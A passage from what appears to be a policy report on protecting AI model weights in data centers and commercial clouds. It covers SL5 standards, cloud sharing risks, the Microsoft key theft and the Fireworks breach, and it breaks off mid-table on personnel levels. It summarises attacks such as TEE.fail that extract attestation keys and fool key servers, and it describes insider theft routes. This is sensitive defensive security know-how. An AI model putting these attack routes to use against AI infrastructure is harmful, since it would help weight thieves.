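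Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices in a planning exercise that involved a RAND researcher. They started from a generic data center, removed every step and feature that its purpose did not require, and then set rules for whatever remained. The result tolerates delays, runs fixed software, has no networking and needs very few people on site. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a company that wants SL5 should build a small special-purpose hall rather than try to raise a whole commercial campus to that level. Their slides give no measurements to support this conclusion, so it is best read as the judgment of experienced designers.

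The US government's standard is at an earlier stage. NIST, the government's standards agency, released Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026 as SP 800-239. It covers the computers, storage and networks of an AI data center, but leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The draft mentions that high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways but gives no figure. It also assumes a gateway open to outside users, which the SL5 draft prohibits.

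More official guidance is probably coming. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND, and a framework for an AI data center standard from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL5 team is also prototyping mock data centers with leading AI developers, according to a staff profile from MATS, an AI safety research program. An architect who has to finish drawings before any of this is final can use the SL5 draft for the building and NIST's draft for the systems inside it.

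### Would it stop a top-priority state operation?

Some people with experience in formal security work think no set of measures could keep a file in daily use safe for two years from one of a state's highest-priority operations. A state can recruit or blackmail staff, tamper with chips at the factory or plant an attack in training data, and a secure building does little to prevent any of these. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects attacks hidden in data.

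Even if the doubters are right, the measures can be worth their cost. An attacker who needs 185 days, or has to carry drives past guards, is more likely to be discovered and may end up with a model that open models have nearly matched. Very few states can mount an operation on the scale the draft considers, and each can mount only a few at a time. A building that forces them to use one of those operations will keep out less capable attackers.

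A harder objection to answer is that organizations often reject full protection as too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and still call it full protection. The SL5 draft leaves room for this because the company chooses the bandwidth cap, selects which parts of ICD 705 apply and certifies its own building. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but Thiergart and colleagues state that contributing does not imply endorsing all of it. A company could limit the risk of dilution by writing the numerical requirements into the building specification before construction and letting outsiders test the finished hall against them. If a hall can't meet the requirements, the company should at least know that before it puts a dangerous model there.

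### The cost of waiting

Almost everyone who has written on the subject expects security to cost less when it is part of the original design than when it is added later, but nobody seems to have published a measured ratio of the two costs for an AI data center. Guo and Tomlinson state that designing security in lowers the cost of later fixes, but give no figures. IAPS drew a similar conclusion from 21 experts. DoD's criteria refer to a companion manual that tabulates what security adds to the cost of common building types, which could support a rough estimate for the shell of a data hall. The manual doesn't give the cost of later changes to a working data hall.

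Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a paper from the Security Industry Association, puts physical security at 5% or less of the cost of building a data center, and sometimes under 1% at the largest companies. Owners often cut security equipment late in the design to save money, then retrofit it later. Typical mistakes include wiring points in the wrong place and fences that aren't working when the data center opens. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in larger budgets, but the mistakes are specific and plausible. Dunton gives no retrofit costs or delays.

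However, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that adding shielding, filters and sensors to an existing data center would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks. That is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's value, assuming $4 million per rack. If this were the whole cost, a company could reasonably wait to add these defenses.

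MIRI's estimate doesn't cover the whole cost of reaching SL5. MIRI is concerned with checking compliance with an international agreement, where inspectors need to catch a data center's owner cheating only once. Protecting weights is harder because a single successful theft is enough for a spy. The estimate also accepts small leaks that a SCIF would not, assumes mass production, and leaves out guards and inspections. It comes from a three-week study, and no one has built the system. Still, it suggests that materials are a small part of the total cost.

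Lost time is probably a much larger part of the cost. A 100 MW hall would hold about 35,000 chips, which at 72 to a rack would fill roughly 490 racks worth nearly $2 billion at MIRI's price. If the company writes them off over five years, each idle month costs about $32 million, and a six-month closure nearly $200 million. By comparison, the whole building might cost around $1 billion, of which the owner would have spent $10 million to $50 million on physical security at Dunton's percentages.

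These numbers allow a rough test of when to build early. If full shielding adds $100 million during construction, and the same work later costs $100 million plus $200 million in idle chips, building it in pays off when the chance of ever needing it is above one in three. If the company could cut the loss from idle chips to $50 million by moving most of them to other sites during the work, the threshold would rise to two in three. All of these figures except the value of the chips are guesses. The calculation also leaves out the main reason for building early, which is that a company with a dangerous new model may not be able to wait six months.

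### Leaving the option open

An AI company that doubts it will need SL5 can build now only the parts that would require demolition to add later, and leave space for the rest.

| Part of the site | Build or reserve before opening | Add when the need arises |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Empty strip around the hall, space for a guard post | More guards, sensors |
| Shell | Continuous metal layer in floor, walls and roof; sealed openings for pipes | Radio-tight doors, final testing |
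| Entrances | Floor space for vestibules, one large enough for racks | Interlocking doors, sensors |
| Power | Separate feed, space for filters | Filters |
| Cables | Separate empty conduits, a room for encryption equipment | Fiber, alarms, encryption equipment |
| Racks | Strong floor, wide aisles, suitable cooling connections | Shielded racks |
| Outside data | A separate room for screening it | Computers and software |

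The work in the right-hand column takes months rather than years only if the company arranges suppliers in advance. Filters for a large power supply, for example, may have long delivery times if every shielded hall needs them at once. If suppliers are arranged early, everything in the plan except the chips fits the Task Force's six-month target.

A shielded shell also needs maintenance before anyone relies on its shielding. Over several years, technicians will drill holes for new pipes and cables, and each hole can ruin part of the shielding. The landlord has to control that work, record every opening and test the shell occasionally. Otherwise the company may find during an emergency that the shielding it paid for has gaps.

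Shielding only part of the hall reduces the cost further. A 10 MW room in the 100 MW hall would hold about 3,500 chips, enough for a research team to run and study a dangerous model but far too few to train its successor. The company could keep running less dangerous models for customers on the other 90 MW. A developer that expects to train at SL5 needs the full hall, and perhaps a larger one, because each enclave has to fit in a single facility.

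The company's cheapest precautions are to vet the construction crew, restrict who sees the drawings and photograph the inside of each wall before workers close it. DoD's criteria provide for such photographs. They cost very little next to a billion-dollar building, and the company can't take them after the walls are closed.

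## Using a shared commercial cloud

An AI company can take precautions like these only while its landlord is still building. In a commercial cloud, the data hall already exists, and the provider designed the building and its software for customers in general. How secure the weights can be kept there depends on how much the AI company shares with the provider's other customers, and on how well chips can protect the weights from whoever controls the surrounding machines.

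### What a tenant shares

If an engineer at an AI company loads a model onto a hundred rented servers, six of the provider's systems are involved, and most of them also serve every other customer.

The identity system checks the engineer's login and issues a token, a short signed message that the provider's other services accept as proof of the engineer's identity. Someone who can forge tokens can impersonate any customer.

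The provider's control plane picks the servers and starts them. It can also restart them with different software or copy their disks. The provider needs these functions for repairs, but an attacker who took over the control plane could use them to reach the weights.

The weight file comes from the provider's storage service. Providers normally encrypt stored files, but by default their own key service holds the keys and releases them to any request with a valid token and the right permissions. This encryption protects the file if someone steals a drive, but not if an attacker forges a token. A tenant can protect against both by doing its own encryption and keeping the key elsewhere.

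The weights file reaches the servers over a network that also carries other customers' data, and only software separates the two. Sharing the network also rules out one of the best defenses against theft, a hardware cap of one megabit per second on the hall's outside link. That cap would cut off everyone else in the hall, so the tenant has to rely on software limits, which an attacker who controls the provider's network can lift.

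Each server's remote-management processor also passes from one customer to the next. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, altered the processor's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the alteration was still there. A provider can prevent this by rewriting all firmware between customers, but a customer can't easily check that it does.

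The building is shared too. Customers rarely enter a large provider's halls, but technicians and contractors come in to work on everyone's machines.

### The 2023 Microsoft key theft

The identity system is the easiest of these to overlook, because it has no location and customers don't see it fail until someone abuses it. The best-documented case is Microsoft's, which the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported on in April 2024. Hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese government had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it by 2021. A flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens let the hackers use the same key to open company and government mailboxes.

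In May and June 2023 the hackers read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department paid for more detailed logs than most customers did and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail, so it discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that other large providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

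The Microsoft breach matters for weights, even though the hackers took mail and the flaw was specific to Microsoft, because none of the 22 affected organizations could have stopped the theft of the key. A customer can't retire a provider's old keys or fix its token checks. It can only require more than a valid token for access to the weights, and have logs good enough to notice when someone else is using its account.

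### Shared machines, reserved machines, a hall or a campus

Providers sell several degrees of separation. Each step keeps other customers further away from the AI company's machines.

| What the company rents | Nearest other customer | What it still shares by default |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machines | On the same server | All six systems |
| Reserved machines | In the same hall | Identity system, control plane, storage service, network, building |
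| Reserved hall | Elsewhere on the campus | Identity system, control plane, storage service, links out of the campus |
| Reserved campus | At another site | Identity system, control plane, often the storage service |

On a shared server, only the provider's software separates one customer from another. Some providers also split a single AI chip between customers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that broke the isolation between users sharing an Nvidia Grace Hopper chip. The attack did not recover anyone's model inputs or outputs, and the paper's reviewers were unsure whether it would work on other systems. An AI company can avoid the problem by reserving whole servers, which costs little extra because a leading model fills them anyway.

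A company that reserves a whole hall can ask for physical measures that nobody could impose on a room full of other people's machines, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, a ban on personal devices and its own list of people who may enter. Reserving a campus also gives the company control over the fence, the guards and the empty land around the hall.

The last column of the table changes much less than the middle one. A company could rent an entire campus and still depend on the same identity system and control plane as the provider's smallest customer. A stolen signing key like Microsoft's could work just as well against a campus as against a single machine. To separate the software too, the company has to pay the provider to run and update a second copy of its control plane, with its own keys and staff. New features then arrive later and faults take longer to fix, because the provider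 can't simply roll out the changes it made for everyone else.

### How confidential computing works

Another approach is to leave the provider's systems in place and use confidential computing to make the weights unreadable to them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server with Intel main processors and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. With an outside server holding the key to the weights, the sequence is:

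1. The main processor sets aside an area of memory for the customer and encrypts it. The keys stay inside the processor, so the provider's software sees only scrambled data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE.
2. The AI chips start in a protected mode. They encrypt their traffic with the main processor and with each other, and they block the provider's software from reading their memory.
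3. The main processor and the AI chips each produce an attestation, a signed record of what the chip is and what software it has loaded. The signature leads back to the manufacturer, so the provider can't simply make one up.
4. The AI company's key server compares these records with a list of hardware and software that the company has approved.
5. If they match, the key server sends the key to the weight file, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

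The key server should run outside the provider's cloud. If the provider runs it, the company must again trust the provider's identity system. This arrangement, if set up properly, would limit an attack like the one on Microsoft. A forged token might let a hacker download the encrypted file or start a machine in the company's name, but the key server would not release the key to a machine that wasn't running the approved software.

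Confidential computing used to take a lot of computing power, but for some uses it now takes very little. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed well-configured models by 1% to 3% when they answered requests, and standard software by 30% to 40%. The difference comes mainly from the number of commands the main processor sends. Each command takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on, because it then has to cross an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made every step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the whole step into a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

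Training slowed more, by 10% to 13% on eight chips, because the chips constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it. In a hall of 35,000 chips, the same slowdown would be like losing 3,500 to 4,550 of them. The slowdown for training a leading model is unknown, because the researchers used one server and models of about 40 billion parameters. They did not measure traffic between servers, where they expect protection to be harder. They also assumed the protection works and measured only how much it slows the chips. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which develops software for machines protected this way and benefits if the slowdown looks small.

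Customers can already rent some protected machines. Google Cloud documents ones with Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). That study ran models on a single chip, and those models were far smaller than leading ones.

Even when it works perfectly, attestation proves only that a genuine chip has loaded a particular piece of software. If the approved software has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it and the attestation will still look correct. Attestation also can't show where the chip is or who has physical access to it.

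### Attacks on protected chips

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. Most of the attacks required physical access to the server, and the equipment was cheap. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that defeated the encryption and attestation of servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. The hardware cost between $50 and $1,000.

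In October 2025 researchers disclosed a similar attack on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. These keys let them sign false records for any machine. They passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs without any protection, and they extracted secret keys from inside the protected area of a new AMD server. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such work. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) calls it a "three-minute attack" and adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

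For model weights, the false records are worse than the broken encryption, because a key server that received one would send the decryption key to a machine where anyone could read the weights. An attacker could forge a record with a key from any genuine machine of the right type, without tampering with a server in the provider's data center. This would not work if the key server accepted only chips on a list of known individual machines.

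Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. Milan dates from 2021, so a tenant can refuse to use it, but nobody can rule out a similar flaw in the chips that replaced it.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Encryption and attestation on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | $50 to $1,000 |
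| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel attestation, AMD encryption and Nvidia's check, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| Attack on AMD Milan, May 2026 | The secret behind the processor's attestation keys | Software only | None |
| *PAGE404*, October 2026 | Isolation between users of one Nvidia chip | A share of the same chip | None |

The chip makers do not regard the physical attacks as faults to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. The server in Asad and Grunseid's tests used a Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't correct the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

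Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check where a protected machine is, or accept only individual processors they know are in a secure place. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to give evidence that a protected machine runs in a data center, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way for an organization to vouch for its own machines. These checks would stop an attacker who extracts a key at home and then poses as the provider, but not the provider's own technician, who is already inside the data center. Chuang and colleagues conclude that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud", although confidential computing was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

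Confidential computing is still worth using, though it can't yet replace guards and locks. It stops the provider's administrators from casually reading memory, and a hacker who has taken over the control plane remotely would also need a software flaw in the chips or an accomplice on site to read it.

### What the SL5 draft requires of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or opens the machine. The table compares their main requirements with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

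| SL5 draft requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Built-in identity, key storage and attestation | The chip signs its own attestation |
| Encrypted traffic between chips | Available within a server |
| The chip itself keeps the server out of its memory | Depends on the main processor's protected area |
| The chip runs only approved code | Checking the code also depends on the main processor |
| Resistance to tampering with the processor cores and memory | Physical attacks are outside the vendor's threat model |

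Blackwell's dependence on the main processor is a serious weakness because TEE.fail broke that processor's security. A chip that controlled access to its own memory could keep it protected even if the main processor were compromised. Under the draft, the AI chip would block the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and restore it only after encrypting the results.

Approving each piece of code separately isn't enough either, because an attacker could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible fixes. One is for the chip to check the sequence as well as each operation. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this without having to trust the main processor. The other is to fuse a whole workload into a few large blocks of code and verify that these can't leak anything, alone or in combination. An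 AI company could try the second approach without the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have to maintain more complicated software. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach suits normal work such as training and fine-tuning.

They also list as an open question whether chips that meet the requirements will be on sale in time. A tenant has less influence over this than a large buyer, since the provider usually orders the chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry and government ranked possible projects, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

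### The October 2026 Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks sells access to open AI models and lets customers train their own versions. It had two intrusions in October 2026, which news summaries have tended to treat as one.

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account of both company bulletins, reports that the intruder read settings in which customers had stored passwords and access keys for other services. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. On November 9, after an investigation by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks announced that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

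The other intrusion began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted the machines Fireworks used for research and development. The next day the attacker reached those machines through the provider and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed source who said the attacker took tens of thousands of files.

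The Bloomberg story attributes the exposure of incomplete models to the stolen credentials, not to the cloud provider. This weakens the case as evidence that attackers can reach weights through a rented cloud. It does show that attackers can get from a provider to a customer's development machines within about a day. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected that intrusion the same day, so fast detection did not prevent the loss.

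The exposed weights probably had little value to a state. Fireworks works with open models, so these were most likely customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The attackers belonged to a criminal market in stolen access to AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites cases in which such thieves ran up over $100,000 in charges billed to a victim in a day. Criminals therefore have a reason to break into AI clouds even if they have no use for weights, and they may come across weights once inside.

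The damage also reached Uber, which found that an attacker had used its AI vendor's credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts never fired because the credentials were valid. David notes that the companies all point to Fireworks but that none has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all the incidents.

Fireworks responded by revoking credentials, removing excess permissions and switching off some self-service data transfers. According to 杨, it also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. A customer that trains valuable weights with a provider like this should ask whether it offers such an environment, and pay for it before a breach. The customer should also ask which clouds the provider rents from, since some Fireworks customers' data was exposed through a company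 they may never have heard of.

### Is a large cloud safer than a site of one's own?

Supporters of the large clouds argue that Amazon, Google and Microsoft protect their systems better than a young AI company could. Their security teams have fought state hackers for years, and they can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. They also design some of their own security hardware. An AI company that ran everything itself would have to hire scarce specialists, and would make beginner's mistakes just as its weights became worth stealing. The Microsoft case doesn't refute this, because a small company can also fail to retire an old signing key, and it may have no customer like the State Department to detect the intrusion.

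Critics of sharing reply that a large cloud gives attackers ways in that no tenant can close. Anyone with a credit card can become a customer, so an attacker can look for flaws from a legitimate account. A single provider also holds the data of so many governments and companies that leading states will attack it whether or not it hosts any AI weights. An intelligence agency might have broken into its control plane years before a dangerous model arrives.

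Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the attacker. Suppose a criminal gang has a 6% chance a year of stealing the weights from a site that the AI company runs alone. At a large cloud, the better-defended site might have a 2% risk and the shared systems might add another 1%, for a total of about 3%, so the cloud is clearly safer. Against a leading state, the company's own site might have a 50% risk, the cloud's site 30%, and the shared systems another 30%. The cloud's total risk is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so the risk from the shared systems cancels out the benefit of the better-defended site.

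A third option is for the large provider to run the hall on a separate identity system and control plane. In the example, which uses invented numbers, this brings the risk back down towards 30%. The company keeps the provider's expertise and avoids most of the sharing, but prices are higher, updates are slower, and it still has to trust the provider's own staff.

### What is attainable at each level

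A commercial cloud can reach SL3, but not with default settings. The example hall scored SL2 in 2028 because of its shared control plane. An assessor could raise that score if the company reserved its servers, encrypted the weights with its own key, and released the key only to attested machines whose processors are on a known list. A gang that broke into the control plane would then need a further flaw to read the weights. This should also satisfy Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+". The provider's staff remain the weak point, because SL3 covers insiders and a bribed technician could afford the equipment for the physical attacks. The score therefore holds only if the provider controls who may open a server.

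**SL4** needs a separate hall, because better settings on an ordinary cloud aren't enough. The hardware cap on outgoing data, the ban on personal devices and the protection against simple TEMPEST attacks all require a room without other customers. The hall also needs its own control plane and identity system, since the Microsoft hackers were the kind of attacker SL4 is meant to stop. Large providers have the skills to run such a hall. It should use confidential computing as one of the four independent layers RAND requires, but the company shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because an intelligence agency that found a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan chips would keep it secret.

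**SL5** rules out the shared cloud. A control plane that customers reach over the internet can't run a network with no outside connections, so the weights need a separate facility, whoever owns it. A cloud provider could in principle operate one, and RAND's proposed inference-only design suggests what it might look like. How to serve a model to the public at SL5 remains an unsolved problem in any facility.

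Nobody knows whether chips that can protect weights from someone with physical access will exist by 2028 or 2029. Chip makers have probably settled much of the design of their 2028 products. A company planning an SL5 facility for that date should assume that anyone who can open a server can extract its weights, and should spend its money on controlling physical access to the servers.

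## Limiting what the provider's staff can reach

Guards and locks keep outsiders away from the servers but let the provider's own staff in. In a rented data hall, the AI company doesn't hire these people, can't dismiss them and usually doesn't know their names. It depends on the provider to limit what each of them can do, and it needs a way to check that the limits work.

### Who could touch the weights

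| Role | Normal access | What a dishonest one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Logs in to faulty servers, often at night | Copy memory or disks during a real repair |
| Control-plane developer | Writes the software that starts, moves and repairs customers' machines | Ship an update that copies data from chosen machines |
| Technician | Opens servers and swaps drives, chips and cables | Attach a device to the memory, or keep a drive that should go to the shredder |
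| Contractor, such as a guard or cooling engineer | Enters the hall or connects to its equipment remotely | Plant a device or let someone else in |
| Administrator of permissions and logs | Decides who may do what | Grant access, then delete the record |
| Executive | None of the above | Order several of the others to help and call it routine work |

A technician works on one server at a time but may still be able to reach a whole model. A server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips has about two terabytes of chip memory, so one or two servers can hold all the weights. A control-plane developer, who may never enter the building, could reach every server the provider runs with one altered update. Executives are the hardest to guard against because most controls work only as long as the provider wants them to.

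### Six controls and their gaps

Careful providers no longer give staff *standing access*, meaning permanent permission to log in to customers' machines. An engineer who has to fix a fault requests access, and the system grants it for a few hours. This leaves hackers fewer powerful accounts to steal, but an insider can still get access by waiting for a fault or causing one. The AI company can ask for a record of every grant on its machines and compare it with the faults it knows about. Accounts that bypass the system won't appear in that record, so an outside auditor has to look for them on the servers.

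Some providers also let the customer approve each session in which provider staff get access. Microsoft sells this as Customer Lockbox and Google as Access Approval. The control is weakest when a plausible request arrives during an outage in the middle of the night, because the person on call is under pressure to approve it. Microsoft's documentation also exempts emergencies and legal demands, so an insider could claim an emergency, or a government could make a legal demand, to get access without approval. The customer can test the control by refusing a harmless request and checking that nobody logs in anyway, but this test doesn't cover sessions that never generate a request.

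Recording every command discourages casual snooping and helps investigators, but it doesn't stop a theft. An insider with a fast link can copy a large model in under half an hour, so a reviewer who reads the recording the next morning learns who took the weights only after they are gone. The company should receive the recordings on its own systems while each session is running, so that nobody at the provider can delete them. It can then have the provider stage a harmless violation without warning the reviewers, and measure how long the reviewers take to notice.

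A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve or watch the work. Suppose two of a provider's 200 engineers secretly work for the same spy agency. If the system picks approvers at random, a request from one spy has a 1 in 199 chance (about 0.5%) of going to the other. If the spy can withdraw requests and try again, the chance rises to about 40% over 100 attempts. If engineers choose their own approvers, the rule does nothing to stop this pair. The system therefore has to pick the approver and raise an alarm when someone keeps withdrawing requests. A customer can check the rule by reading the approval records or, better, by supplying the second person itself.

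If the AI company encrypts the weights and keeps the keys on its own systems, copied files and stolen drives are useless to the provider's staff. This doesn't protect the weights in a running machine's memory, and even confidential computing can't reliably keep out someone who opens the server. Holding the keys is the easiest of these controls to check, because the company can withhold them and see whether the provider's machines can still load the model.

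In the strictest design, the provider's staff can't log in at all. On Amazon's Nitro servers, separate cards manage the machine, and Amazon has built no administrator account for its staff. They can only send commands from a fixed list. The remaining risk comes from the developers who write the cards' software and the technicians who can open the case. Customers can't inspect the cards, so they rely on signed records of the software and on outside reviews, which describe the system only as it was when reviewed.

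### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy, which then promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights were in many Amazon and Google data centers, and Microsoft had just announced that it would host Claude too. All three companies compete with Anthropic in AI. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the company's business.

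Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same ASL-3 protections in its partners' clouds as everywhere else, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a different answer. He understood an insider as anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them, and Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under those protections.

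Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider, which was someone with access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought this could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included data-center staff, and that most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said the term was meant for people authorized to access the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had that authorization, and he didn't know why the policy used the broader wording. Habryka answered that most data-center managers and executives lack that authorization, so they weren't among the insiders excluded from Anthropic's promise.

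Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording of Anthropic's promise. If the provider's staff counted as insiders, the promise didn't cover many of the people best placed to steal the weights. If they didn't, Anthropic had promised to stop Google or Amazon from opening servers in their own buildings, which probably no tenant could do. One commenter objected that competently run clouds already prevent this, citing Amazon's claim of "zero operator access" on Nitro and a review by the security firm NCC Group that supported it. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking it, and the attacks on protected chips since 2025 support his point.

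Anthropic's side is more persuasive on the likelihood of such a theft. Executives would risk prison and the loss of every other cloud customer's trust, and Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would find an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Another commenter raised the more practical worry that criminal gangs usually get in by taking over an employee's account, so a policy that excludes insiders also weakens the promise against criminals.

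Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The paper proposes that developers report their insider defenses confidentially to regulators, because a published report would help a malicious insider. A tenant could ask its cloud provider for the same kind of confidential report.

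### Microsoft's digital escorts

Approvals and recordings help only if someone can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. For nearly a decade, many of the people Microsoft relied on to protect Pentagon systems could not tell the difference.

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Engineers around the world, including in China, maintain Microsoft's cloud. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Pentagon officials had suggested Microsoft hire Americans to do the work, but Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with them, considered this too expensive. Microsoft instead used US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the Pentagon's systems.

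An engineer in China would file a repair request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the federal cloud. One team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges each month.

The escorts often couldn't judge what they were pasting because staffing companies had hired them for their clearances. One advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. One escort said training couldn't make up for this because the work varied too much. The government's guidelines for on-site maintenance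 require escorts to be technically qualified as well as cleared.

Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that a US employee reviewed requests, and that automated checks looked for flaws in code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, called the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has shown that an engineer in China misused the system, but the Pentagon was poorly placed to detect misuse. Although Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the program, a security plan it submitted, which ProPublica obtained, mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers. Tom Schiller, a former contractor, warned the Pentagon in 2024. The inspector general of the Pentagon's IT agency passed his complaint to management and closed the case.

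In the month the story became public, Microsoft pledged to stop using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems. In September the Pentagon banned its cloud contractors from using China-based engineers and, ProPublica reported, required a record of all maintenance by foreign engineers. In December Congress wrote a ban covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into the annual defense law, with yearly briefings to follow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered an investigation and an outside audit, but the Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about their progress that December.

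These changes determine which countries the engineers may work from, but they don't ensure that the escorts understand the work. Microsoft wouldn't tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts, and it confirmed a similar arrangement in another of its government clouds. An AI company can do better by using its own engineers as escorts on the machines that hold its weights. These engineers would know less about the provider's systems than the provider's staff do, so the two companies should agree in advance on a library of short repair scripts. The escort then only has to check that a command matches one both companies have reviewed, and any other command would have to wait for a specialist.

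### The Google engineer

Companies also try to hire people who won't steal, but a dishonest employee can go unnoticed for a long time even at a company with excellent security. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. Ding was meanwhile starting an AI company in China. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a US office while Ding was in China, which made the entry log look normal.

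A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but the theft convictions stood. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so, and the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned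 Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding took documents rather than weights, and a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped him. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to a few megabytes, which a link of one megabit per second can carry in about a minute. Such documents still matter for the security of weights because a later thief could use them to learn how the provider builds its machines. His prison sentence also weakens deterrence. Each theft count carried up to ten years, and an insider who expects less than a year may find a foreign company's offer attractive.

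### The SL5 draft's personnel levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Contractors who develop critical hardware or components also get a level. A separate document defines the levels in full.

| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
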